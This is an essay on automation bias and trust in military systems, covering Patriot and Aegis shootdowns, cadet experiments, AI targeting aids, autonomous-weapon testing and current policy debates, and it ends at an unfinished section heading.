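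Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where its computer has many more chances to confuse a missile with something else. The Army therefore told crews not to use automatic mode when it introduced Patriot in 1984. Crews began using it in the Gulf War of 1991, because ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to control every step. Hawley thinks the Army came out of that war overconfident. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the dangers of relying on automation in air defence, but could not persuade the Army to be more cautious.

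Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, describes how a Patriot battery in that war failed to intercept a Scud missile that hit a US barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The computer had been running for so long that a timing error made its tracking inaccurate. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they did not expect crews to leave the computer on for long periods, so nobody treated it as urgent.

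### A Tornado taken for a missile

Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot missile crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The aircraft did not answer their identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. The crew fired, and both airmen died.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. All coalition aircraft used a second, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it, though the code might not have helped if the transponder had no power. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew reached their headquarters by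 radio through another battery and could not see the wider picture of aircraft in the area.

The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the threat from Iraq.

The crew could still have waited, and the inquiry found that the system would then probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting might have killed them if the missile had been real, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training had not concentrated on recognising false alarms.

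The inquiry estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from the classification to the Tornado's destruction. The longer figure includes the missile's flight, so the two figures do not necessarily conflict.

The British inquiry listed firing doctrine and training as one of eight contributory factors. The US investigation found no negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The crew trusted the system too much, but they had little other evidence to check it against. They are therefore a less clear case of automation bias than the students in Skitka's flight simulation, who had accurate gauges in front of them.

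### An order to get ready

After the Tornado's loss, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby so that someone could check again before firing. But on 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, killing its pilot, Nathan White.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the military's findings. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery then also reported a missile, and each unit's report made the others more confident.

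The second report was probably weaker evidence than it seemed, because interference between the two batteries' radars may have misled both. Ding describes how Patriot radars that were close together and following the same aircraft could produce false missile tracks.

Accounts differ about the order to fire. The military's summary says the command centre ordered two missiles launched. According to Hawley, the officer in charge there ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to "ready" and meant only to prepare. But the officer had forgotten, or never known, that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. On Hawley's account, the standby rule failed because lifting it had the same effect as an order to fire.

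Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, which he thought undeserved. The Post reports that the military decided against any disciplinary action.

In a third incident, which injured nobody, a US F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery after its radar locked on to the aircraft.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reviewed how the Patriot missile system performed in Iraq. It judged the missile defence a substantial success because the batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and almost certainly stopped them all. Patriot operated largely automatically, and its crews were trained to trust the software. The board found that this approach would have suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for airspace with many friendly aircraft.

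During those 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, and Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or only one for every 20,500 missions. It also engaged nine real missiles, so 18% of its 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft. A crew deciding whether to fire needs a figure like the 18%, because they make that decision only after the system has reported a threat. The share of false reports may have been even higher, since crews could have recognised some as false and held their fire.

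The Board also found that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed the system, and recommended giving operators more control.

Hawley doubts that human control is much use without expertise. He concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automatic one. Before the war, the Army shortened training, relied on repetitive drills and used less experienced crews. A general who asked for Hawley's help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley also thinks that people are bad at supervising automation in general, for much the same reasons Bainbridge gave.

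The Army later accepted that the system could be wrong and taught crews how to question its classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had not made training much longer, and that crews still made similar mistakes in tests when something unexpected happened.

Ding places more blame on how the Army bought the system. Raytheon, the main contractor, left most operator feedback until the design was nearly complete, when changes were expensive. This helps explain why a known IFF problem reached the battlefield, and it is consistent with Hawley's criticism of the training.

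### The *Vincennes* and Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. It was the crew's first battle. Intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another US warship, the *Stark*, the year before.

Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* says the *Vincennes* picked up a military IFF signal, probably from an F-14 fighter on the ground there, and an operator matched it to the airliner. The crew came to believe an F-14 was approaching, and some reported that it was descending towards them. About four minutes after the airliner appeared on their radar, Captain Will Rogers decided to fire. Two missiles destroyed the plane and killed all 290 people on board.

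Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first told the public that Iran Air Flight 655 had been diving at more than 500 mph outside its normal air corridor. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's inquiry, released as the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). It found that the plane had been climbing at 10,000 feet, inside the corridor, and flying more slowly than Crowe had said, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported. Aegis had given the crew accurate data, including the climb.

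### Did the crew reject what Aegis showed?

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses the case to show that algorithm aversion can lead to deaths. It says that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. An earlier Georgetown University study, *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), also says that Aegis identified the plane as civilian, but says only that the crew did not seem to recognise the information.

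The inquiry's findings fit the earlier wording better. Aegis measured the altitude correctly and detected the airliner's civilian transponder signal, but it did not necessarily tell the crew that the plane was civilian. Crowe says in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* that the plane would have stayed "unidentified, assumed hostile" even without the mistaken military signal.

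Rejecting the altitude data would have meant seeing that it showed the plane climbing and disbelieving it. The main explanations for the reports of a descent do not require anyone to have done this.

| Explanation | What it implies about trust in Aegis |
|---|---|
| The crew expected an attack and misread the display under stress. | They failed to take in correct data. |
| Someone read the plane's falling distance from the ship as its altitude. | They believed a correct number but misunderstood it. |
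| Someone called up the altitude of a different aircraft. | They relied on correct data about the wrong plane. |

The inquiry favoured the first explanation, according to Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines*. The third comes from a later reconstruction, which Ding describes. The *Vincennes* first tracked the airliner as number 4474. Another US ship, the *Sides*, had entered it under a different number, and Aegis automatically adopted that one. The number 4474 then passed to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone on the *Vincennes* who asked for the altitude of 4474 would have seen the Navy aircraft's falling altitude. Ding considers this explanation possible but unproven. If it is right, the crew made their mistake by relying on the system.

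The display made all these errors easier to make. Operators had to call up speed and altitude on a separate, smaller screen, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report to Show Human Error in Downing of Airbus, ABC Says*. The display did not show whether a plane was climbing or descending, so they had to compare altitude readings taken at different times. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had worked on Aegis in the 1970s, told Ding that he had argued fiercely for an indicator that would show this.

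The false report that the plane was descending may not have been decisive, either. Crowe said that it came after Rogers had received permission to fire, and only 20 to 30 seconds before he fired. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*, Rogers had already announced that he might shoot when the plane was 20 miles away. A correct report that the plane was climbing could still have stopped him, but he already believed it was a threat.

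The crew of the *Vincennes* therefore failed to use correct data, with terrible results, but there is little evidence that they distrusted the machine that supplied it.

### How the Army and Navy prepared their crews

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare the US Army and Navy because their systems, Patriot and Aegis, work in similar ways, though the services used them differently. Both systems can leave identification to people, identify targets automatically, or fire without human input while a person watches.

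| | Army crews with Patriot | Navy crews with Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Usual way of working | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default. | Several qualified sailors help to identify each radar track. |
| Training | Crews practised routine drills and learned to trust the system. | A 1991 manual warned that the IFF equipment might not work properly. |
| Responsibility | Operators tended to leave decisions to the system. | The manual stressed the duties of the sailors on watch. |

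Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita conclude that the Army was biased towards the system and the Navy towards the human, and that both approaches can fail. The evidence on the Army is fairly direct, because the guidance dates from the year before the accidents and several investigations criticised the training. The Navy manual appeared three years after the *Vincennes* accident, so it is weak evidence of what that crew had learned.

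The manual also shows that people who doubt a machine may still fire. It told sailors to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and they could not get the correct IFF response. A sailor who followed this advice would consider the equipment unreliable but still take the lack of a correct response as a reason to shoot.

Navy crews may have had few chances to learn when their displays could mislead them. Ding cites a government review, released shortly after the accident, which found that crews in Aegis tests could often predict when simulated threats would arrive and from which direction.

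We cannot tell from two accidents which approach is safer. They happened 15 years apart, one on land and the other at sea during a gun battle, and we know about these crews because they fired at the wrong aircraft. A fair comparison would also count the times when crews fired correctly or doubted a false alarm and held fire, but such cases seldom lead to a public inquiry.

The accidents show that leaving the final decision to a person is not enough to prevent such mistakes. They suggest that crews need both better evidence and better judgement. An IFF signal from the wrong aircraft misled the *Vincennes* crew, and the lack of a signal misled the crew that shot down the Tornado.

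### Cadets and the public

In a 2022 experiment, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn measured both kinds of error among 9,000 adults in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether each belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and made about half the advice wrong.

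People with a little background in AI were the most prone to automation bias, or trusting it too much, while those with the most background were better calibrated. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. There is less evidence about people who know a lot, because only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

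Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look at the picture would give the right answer, they estimate that wrong advice from the AI led cadets to switch to the wrong answer 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%), compared with 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%) for the comparison group. The estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI.

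Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was thoroughly tested as when it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. The young people in the public sample hardly distinguished between well-tested advisers and those still in testing.

The study's figures for algorithm aversion are harder to accept. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of their answers and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. But the cadets' figure is a share of 516 rounds, close to the total number of easier rounds in which they received AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524). The figure therefore seems to include rounds in which the cadet already agreed with the AI and had no reason to switch. If so, in many of the 229 apparent rejections, the cadet was keeping a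 correct answer.

It is also unclear why the cadets had a lower rate of automation bias. The study suggests that military training and lessons about AI may have helped, but background in AI did not predict these errors once the analysis accounted for whether someone was a cadet. However, this test could have missed a curved relationship like the one in the larger study.

Skill may be part of the explanation. Cadets got 77% of the practice pictures right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice, even if the adviser is wrong half the time. The study adjusted for practice scores, but a score from five pictures is only a rough measure of skill. The groups also differed in nationality, and AI progressed rapidly in the three years between the two surveys.

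The task had time limits, but no lives depended on the answer and no commander was waiting for it. It lasted only ten rounds, and the AI adviser was often wrong, whereas Patriot crews had heard for years how well their system worked. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how cadets treat an unfamiliar aid than of how officers would treat one that had hardly ever failed. It also did not test whether cadets would notice a threat that the AI had missed.

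### Targeting aids in Gaza and Iran

Patriot and Aegis crews had to decide whether to shoot at something that seemed to be attacking them. Armies now also use AI to suggest whom or what to attack. This can leave more time for checking, but commanders may use that time to attack more targets instead.

In Gaza, Israel has used the systems Gospel and Lavender to recommend targets and search large databases of suspected combatants. According to early press reports, operators had only seconds to decide on each target Lavender generated. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think these reports were probably wrong. Citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, they say how Israel used Lavender reflected the levels of confidence its commanders were willing to accept.

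The two accounts differ on who was at fault. If operators had only seconds, their review was little more than a formality. If commanders accepted uncertain identifications, an operator could examine a target carefully, follow the rules and still approve the wrong person. Both accounts could be true, since commanders who accept more doubtful targets also give operators more of them to review. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin give no measured review times or rejection rates that would settle the question.

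In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and helps identify targets. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a Bloomberg report that information reached senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and that this helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time. Before the war, a 20-person US Army unit using Maven had matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

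People still made the decisions, but it is unclear from these accounts how carefully they checked the recommendations. Suppose a team must approve 2,000 targets in ten days, working 20 hours a day and considering one target at a time. It has six minutes for each. That may be enough to confirm that a building is a missile depot, if the team has independent evidence, but not to find out who is inside.

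To judge whether the reviews were careful, outsiders would need to know how often the system was wrong and how many of those errors the reviewers caught before a strike. They could not judge this from a high approval rate.

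## Can soldiers have good grounds to trust an autonomous weapon?

The people who approved Lavender's and Maven's targets may have checked them badly, but they could reject one. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. Soldiers therefore have to decide beforehand whether to trust it, and they have much less evidence than a customer at a cash machine.

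| | Cash machine | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Past uses | Millions a day, in similar conditions | Few in combat, in conditions that vary |
| Feedback | The customer can count the notes at once | Soldiers may never learn who or what they hit |
| Undoing an error | The bank can refund the money | Nobody can undo a death |
| Who bears the loss | The customer or the bank | Often civilians or friendly troops who had no say |
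| Opponents | Thieves, who seldom gain from a short payout | An enemy who gains from the weapon's errors |

Cheap drones could build a much longer record than Patriot's 11 engagements in Iraq, but a long record is useful only if someone finds out what each strike hit. Soldiers will usually notice if a weapon lets an attacker through but may not hear that it killed a farmer two miles away, so their experience can make the weapon look safer than it is.

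An enemy can also make a good record misleading. Suppose a certain paint pattern fools a weapon's camera, and one vehicle in 10,000 has it by chance. The weapon will do very well in tests, but an enemy who discovers the pattern can paint it on every vehicle.

### Roff and Danks: knowing what and knowing why

Heather Roff and David Danks argue that a good record is not enough reason to trust the most autonomous weapons. In *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, they distinguish "thin" trust from "thick" trust. Thin trust means knowing what someone or something will do, and requires only reliable behaviour in familiar situations. Thick trust means knowing why they act as they do, which helps people judge how they would behave in a new situation. Their paper *Trust but Verify* (2018) treats trust based on predictability as suitable for every kind of artifact.

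Soldiers need only thin trust in a rifle, but they need thick trust in each other because training cannot cover everything that happens in battle. Suppose a platoon leader tells a sergeant to let no vehicle cross a bridge, and a bus full of wounded civilians arrives. The leader can be fairly sure what the sergeant will do, because she knows what he cares about and that he understands the purpose of the order. She has no such knowledge of an autonomous gun guarding the bridge, and its record may not include anything like the bus.

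Roff and Danks consider weapons that adapt to changing situations and plan beyond their immediate task. These weapons can behave in new ways even in familiar settings, which makes thin trust difficult. Thick trust is also difficult because the weapons lack human beliefs and desires, so soldiers cannot easily work out their reasons. Yet the ability to adapt is most useful in the confused situations where soldiers most need thick trust. Roff and Danks conclude that, at least in the near future, trust in these weapons will fall as their autonomy increases.

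A machine can be unpredictable in its methods and still reliable in its results. A navigation app may choose a road the driver would not have guessed and still reach the right address. Similarly, soldiers might not know which route a drone will take but be confident that it will attack only tanks. However, whether that confidence is justified depends on what the drone will mistake for a tank in smoke or rubble, and soldiers need evidence from those conditions to judge that.

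AI systems can now also give reasons for their decisions in ordinary language. These reasons help with thick trust only if they actually produced the decision and would lead to acceptable decisions in other situations.

Roff and Danks suggest three ways to build trust, and think armies may need all three. A specialist could handle the weapon, much as a dog handler works with a military dog. The whole unit could train with it, starting in boot camp or on low-stakes missions. Armies could also change how they develop and buy weapons, so that everyone involved understands what each weapon is for. RUSI, a British defence think tank, similarly argues that trust in military AI depends on command structures, culture and training as well as reliability.

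Dogs are a helpful comparison because handlers come to trust them without sharing human reasons with them. But a software update can change a weapon overnight, and a soldier's experience with it may then be out of date. There is also little evidence about how well this kind of trust works. *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* (King's College London, 2021) describes research on trust within armed forces as significantly lacking.

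### What tests can show

Suppose an army tests a weapon 300 times and it never attacks the wrong target. By the rule of three, the army can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1%. To lower that limit to 1 in 10,000, the army would need 30,000 trials without an error.

Even then, the limit applies only to conditions like those in the tests. Three hundred trials in an open desert are very weak evidence of how the weapon would perform on a city street where people are carrying tools and furniture. Testers also have to know the right answer in each trial, which is easy when they have placed the targets themselves and much harder in a real war.

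It may not even be clear which weapon to test. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes networks in which one sensor finds a target, a separate program analyses the data and another unit attacks. These parts can change from one attack to the next. An army with 10 types of sensor, three analysis programs and five weapons could combine them in 150 ways. Testing each combination 300 times in just one set of conditions would take 45,000 trials.

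Besides counting trials, engineers can inspect components, use what they know about how the weapon works and run thousands of inexpensive simulations. This can justify more confidence than the rule of three, provided that the simulations include whatever will cause trouble in battle, though they are least likely to include tricks the enemy has not yet invented.

### When 99% accuracy is not enough

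Suppose a classifier labels radar tracks as hostile or not hostile, and is right 99% of the time for both. Only 1 track in 1,000 is hostile. For 100,000 tracks, the results would be:

| | Labelled hostile | Labelled not hostile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Not hostile | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 "hostile" labels are correct, or about 9%. The classifier rarely mislabels a track, but there are so many harmless tracks that most of its "hostile" labels are false alarms. An autonomous weapon that attacked after a single label from this classifier would attack about ten wrong targets for every right one.

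An alert is therefore probably false, even though the classifier is 99% accurate. Without other information, firing makes sense only if letting a hostile aircraft through would do more than ten times as much harm as shooting down a harmless one. An operator who ignored every alert would classify 99.9% of tracks correctly but miss every attack.

A second check can make alerts much more reliable. If it is also 99% accurate and its errors are independent of the classifier's, it will confirm about 98 of the hostile tracks and 10 of the others, so about 91% of the confirmed alerts will be correct. But if the operator just looks at the same data on another screen, the share of correct alerts may stay close to 9%.

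Operators also have to keep making the check after a long run of false alarms, which the busiest students in Manzey and colleagues' chemical plant experiment often failed to do.

The share of alerts that are correct depends heavily on how many tracks are hostile. If half are, as might happen during a missile attack, 99% of the same classifier's "hostile" labels will be correct. Crews therefore need to know how common real threats currently are, and one level of trust will not suit every mission.

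Improving the classifier would also help, but proving the improvement would take a lot of testing. For 90% of alerts to be correct when 1 track in 1,000 is hostile, the classifier could mislabel no more than about 1 in 9,100 harmless tracks as hostile. To show this, testers would need about 27,000 harmless tracks in a row without a false alarm, by the rule of three.

### Comrades, stress and seconds

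Soldiers already trust things they cannot fully inspect. Few could explain how a guided missile steers, and none can read a comrade's mind. It may seem unreasonable to set a stricter standard for trusting an autonomous weapon.

But soldiers can predict what most of their equipment will do, and they share training and ordinary human concerns with their comrades. Copies of a program also have the same faults, so a commander needs stronger evidence before sending out a thousand identical drones than before relying on one soldier.

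Human judgement also fails under stress, as it did on the *Vincennes*. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was approaching, snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos trusted them and authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers.

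Ramos would welcome AI that points out contradictions in the evidence, but still wants a person to make lethal decisions in close ground combat. The incident gives this view limited support, since trust in experienced comrades was part of what went wrong. Ramos makes a better argument with the example of a child crouching by a road, who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. People can use context and social cues to judge which is most likely, and Ramos thinks AI cannot replace that judgement. The example does not show how often people judge such cases correctly in battle.

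Ramos also told the commander immediately that the decision had been his own. His admission is a reason to have someone who can answer for a mistake, but having such a person does not make the mistake less likely.

The most serious objection to checking alerts is that the delay can kill people. Suppose a check takes 30 seconds and catches every false alert. If the target is hostile, the delay causes one extra death on average. If it is harmless, firing without a check kills two people. When 9% of alerts are correct, checking causes 0.09 deaths per alert and prevents about 1.8. When 99% are correct, it causes 0.99 and prevents 0.02. In this example, the crew should check when fewer than two thirds of alerts are correct.

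These numbers are invented, but they show why automatic fire can suit one battle and not another. The reply is weaker for weapons that attack buildings or people who pose no immediate threat, because the attacker can often wait.

### Wider use, limits or a ban

Supporters of wider use tend to emphasise speed. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that US targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, envisages AI starting actions while people monitor it. According to the doctrine, fast warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems". The Pentagon said its AI did not select or strike targets autonomously. Vincent's (2026) *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that the Pentagon also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, due to begin operating by October 2027.

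This position assumes that armies can establish enough trust through testing, or that the danger of being too slow justifies using weapons they trust less. It also assumes that people can monitor fast systems well, which research on complacency gives good reason to doubt.

Others support wider use on moral grounds. In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, Galliott and Scholz (2018) argue for "minimally-just autonomy" to prevent humanitarian errors and attacks on friendly forces. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), a robotics professor who had flown fighters for the US Navy asks whether certification might be a better goal than human control. Certification would make trust depend mostly on evidence gathered before use, so the limits of testing would matter even more.

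Those who favour limits think soldiers can have good grounds for trust in some settings. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to cause errors. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect people in war, would restrict them to striking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while. The bus may be back in civilian use by the time a weapon strikes it.

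Such limits partly answer Roff and Danks. If a weapon attacks only warships on the open sea, its task may be predictable enough for thin trust, which does not require soldiers to understand the weapon's values.

The ICRC also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people. It finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which these weapons would not pose a significant risk to civilians or to wounded or surrendering soldiers. The ICRC is assuming that no practical amount of testing could justify trusting them with that task. An open letter from technology leaders, described in Increment's *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, went further and urged the United Nations to ban all fully autonomous weapons.

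Another argument for a ban is that a machine should never decide to kill someone, no matter how reliable tests show it to be. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called algorithmic targeting a moral line that countries should not cross.

### What current policy asks for

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). It does not ban these weapons, but it requires commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. According to a summary quoted in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), it also calls for weapons to work as intended, stay within a set area, allow people to stop them and resist enemy manipulation.

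These requirements may soon change. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of shortening tests or limiting human judgement. The deadline passed in early September, but no new version had appeared by the end of the month, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, which summarises a Washington Post report.

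A policy also has to reach the people who build the weapons. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials from 10 military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials from three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Without monitoring, soldiers may not find out that a weapon works worse in the field than in tests. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage.

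The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. It calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its capabilities and limits, partly to reduce the risk of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine uncritically. The declaration is not legally binding. Skitka's experiments suggest that such training may help only partly.

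The United Nations talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. Under a December draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), states should test autonomous weapons in realistic simulations, train operators to understand the weapons' limits, and reduce automation bias as far as possible.

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement. But it no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, after Russia and the United States insisted on changes. Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, drawing on the Washington Post, reports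 that the two countries removed a requirement for a person to check certain AI-identified targets before a strike.

These deletions remove much of what soldiers would need for either thin or thick trust. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair told delegates that the text still requires people to be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects. If states interpret that requirement strictly, it could bring back some of the same tests. But states already disagree about what human control means. Türkiye told the group, according to a United Nations transcript, that the text should not be read as requiring constant direct control.

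McFarland's *Reconciling Trust and Control* observed in 2022 that regulators talked about control and hardly ever about trust. But the two are hard to separate, because someone who can stop a weapon still has to know when to stop it.

In November 2026 the convention's members gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention works by consensus, so any of the three can block a requirement that autonomous weapons be predictable.

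## What helps people trust a machine as much as it deserves?

Several of the proposed rules for autonomous weapons would have armies teach people the limits of the machines they use. Researchers have tested this and other ways to match people's trust to what a machine can do, mostly on students and online volunteers doing much safer tasks.

A method that only raises or lowers trust in general swaps one kind of error for another. People who become warier of a machine catch more of its mistakes but also reject more of its correct answers. Letting users adjust an algorithm's output makes them more willing to use it, and giving each part of a system its own voice may help them judge the parts separately, but neither design shows them which answers are wrong.

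### Telling people how often and why it fails

The simplest method is to tell people the machine's error rate, which helps them decide whether to use it at all. A bank employee who judges 70% of cheques correctly has good reason to use an aid that judges 85% correctly. But this figure does not show which cheques the aid will get wrong.

Knowing why a machine fails might help people judge when to trust it, but it can also lead them to trust it too much. If an aid for spotting soldiers mistakes shadows for people, its users can look harder at pictures with shadows. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Mary Dzindolet and colleagues reported three studies in which students used an automated aid to look for a camouflaged soldier in slides of terrain. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable aids. Those who knew why the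 aid might err trusted it more and relied on it more, even when the aid did not deserve that trust.

The explanation therefore restored trust without matching it to the aid's reliability. Perhaps an error seems less alarming when people know its cause. To help people judge when to trust the aid, an explanation has to describe a condition they can recognise in which the aid is likely to err. Telling them that "the aid sometimes confuses other shapes with soldiers" accounts for every error but doesn't help them predict when one will happen.

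Learning a machine's limits can also change what people believe about it without much changing what they do. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) describes a 1994 study in which information about a computer adviser gave people a more accurate idea of its reliability but hardly changed their willingness to take its advice. But in a study of automated cars described in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023), people who learned what a car could and could not do trusted both a good and a poor version more, and had fewer accidents with the poor one, perhaps because they knew better when to take over.

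Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed people a model's limitations instead of just describing them. 418 people in the UK rated 15 of an AI system's predictions of whether a mark on the skin was melanoma, a dangerous cancer. Beforehand, one group saw no example predictions, and three other groups saw confident ones, unconfident ones or one of each. A fifth group also saw that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction a lot, even though the skin was the same.

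This demonstration had little effect. The groups did not differ in their scores on a general trust questionnaire once the analysis accounted for factors such as people's general tendency to trust. When rating single predictions, people who had seen the limitations differed in calibration from those who had seen no examples, but only on three of the six measures of system performance the researchers tried. Whether the examples were confident or unconfident made no detectable difference.

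The study also found no sign that people's calibration improved over the 15 cases. This is not surprising, since the researchers never told them which predictions were right. Someone who counts the notes from a cash machine gets much better feedback.

### Showing confidence case by case

A machine can also show how likely each answer is to be right, so that people doubt mainly the answers most likely to be wrong. This works only if the scores match the results, so that about nine in ten answers marked "90% confident" are correct. Mehrotra and colleagues point out that AI systems do not always meet this standard.

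Designers can grade alarms in the same way. Take the radar classifier that gave 1,098 "hostile" labels, of which only 99 were correct. Suppose it could divide them into warnings and less certain cautions, with these invented results:

| Alert | Hostile | Harmless | Share hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Caution | 19 | 979 | 2% |
| All alerts | 99 | 999 | 9% |

If the crew has time to check only 200 alerts, it will find about 18 hostile aircraft by picking alerts at random, and about 82 by checking all 100 warnings and then 100 cautions.

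The other 17 are among the cautions that nobody checked. The busiest students in the chemical plant experiment often ignored alarms that were right 10% of the time, so a crew may well ignore a caution that is right 2% of the time.

Timely warnings seem to help drivers trust a car as much as it deserves. In one study that Mehrotra and colleagues describe, messages about the driving situation led drivers who trusted the car too little to trust it more, and those who trusted it too much to trust it less. Periods of too much or too little trust became about 40% shorter. In another study, a driving simulator released a lemon scent when the automation became less reliable and lavender when it became more reliable. The scents also helped.

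But better calibration does not always lead to better decisions. Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues found that confidence scores helped people adjust their trust in an AI system, but the benefit depended largely on whether people knew something the AI did not. Suppose an aid is right in 60% of the cases it marks as uncertain, and its user would be right in only 55% of them. The user has reason to doubt the aid but would still make fewer mistakes by following it.

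### Practising with failures

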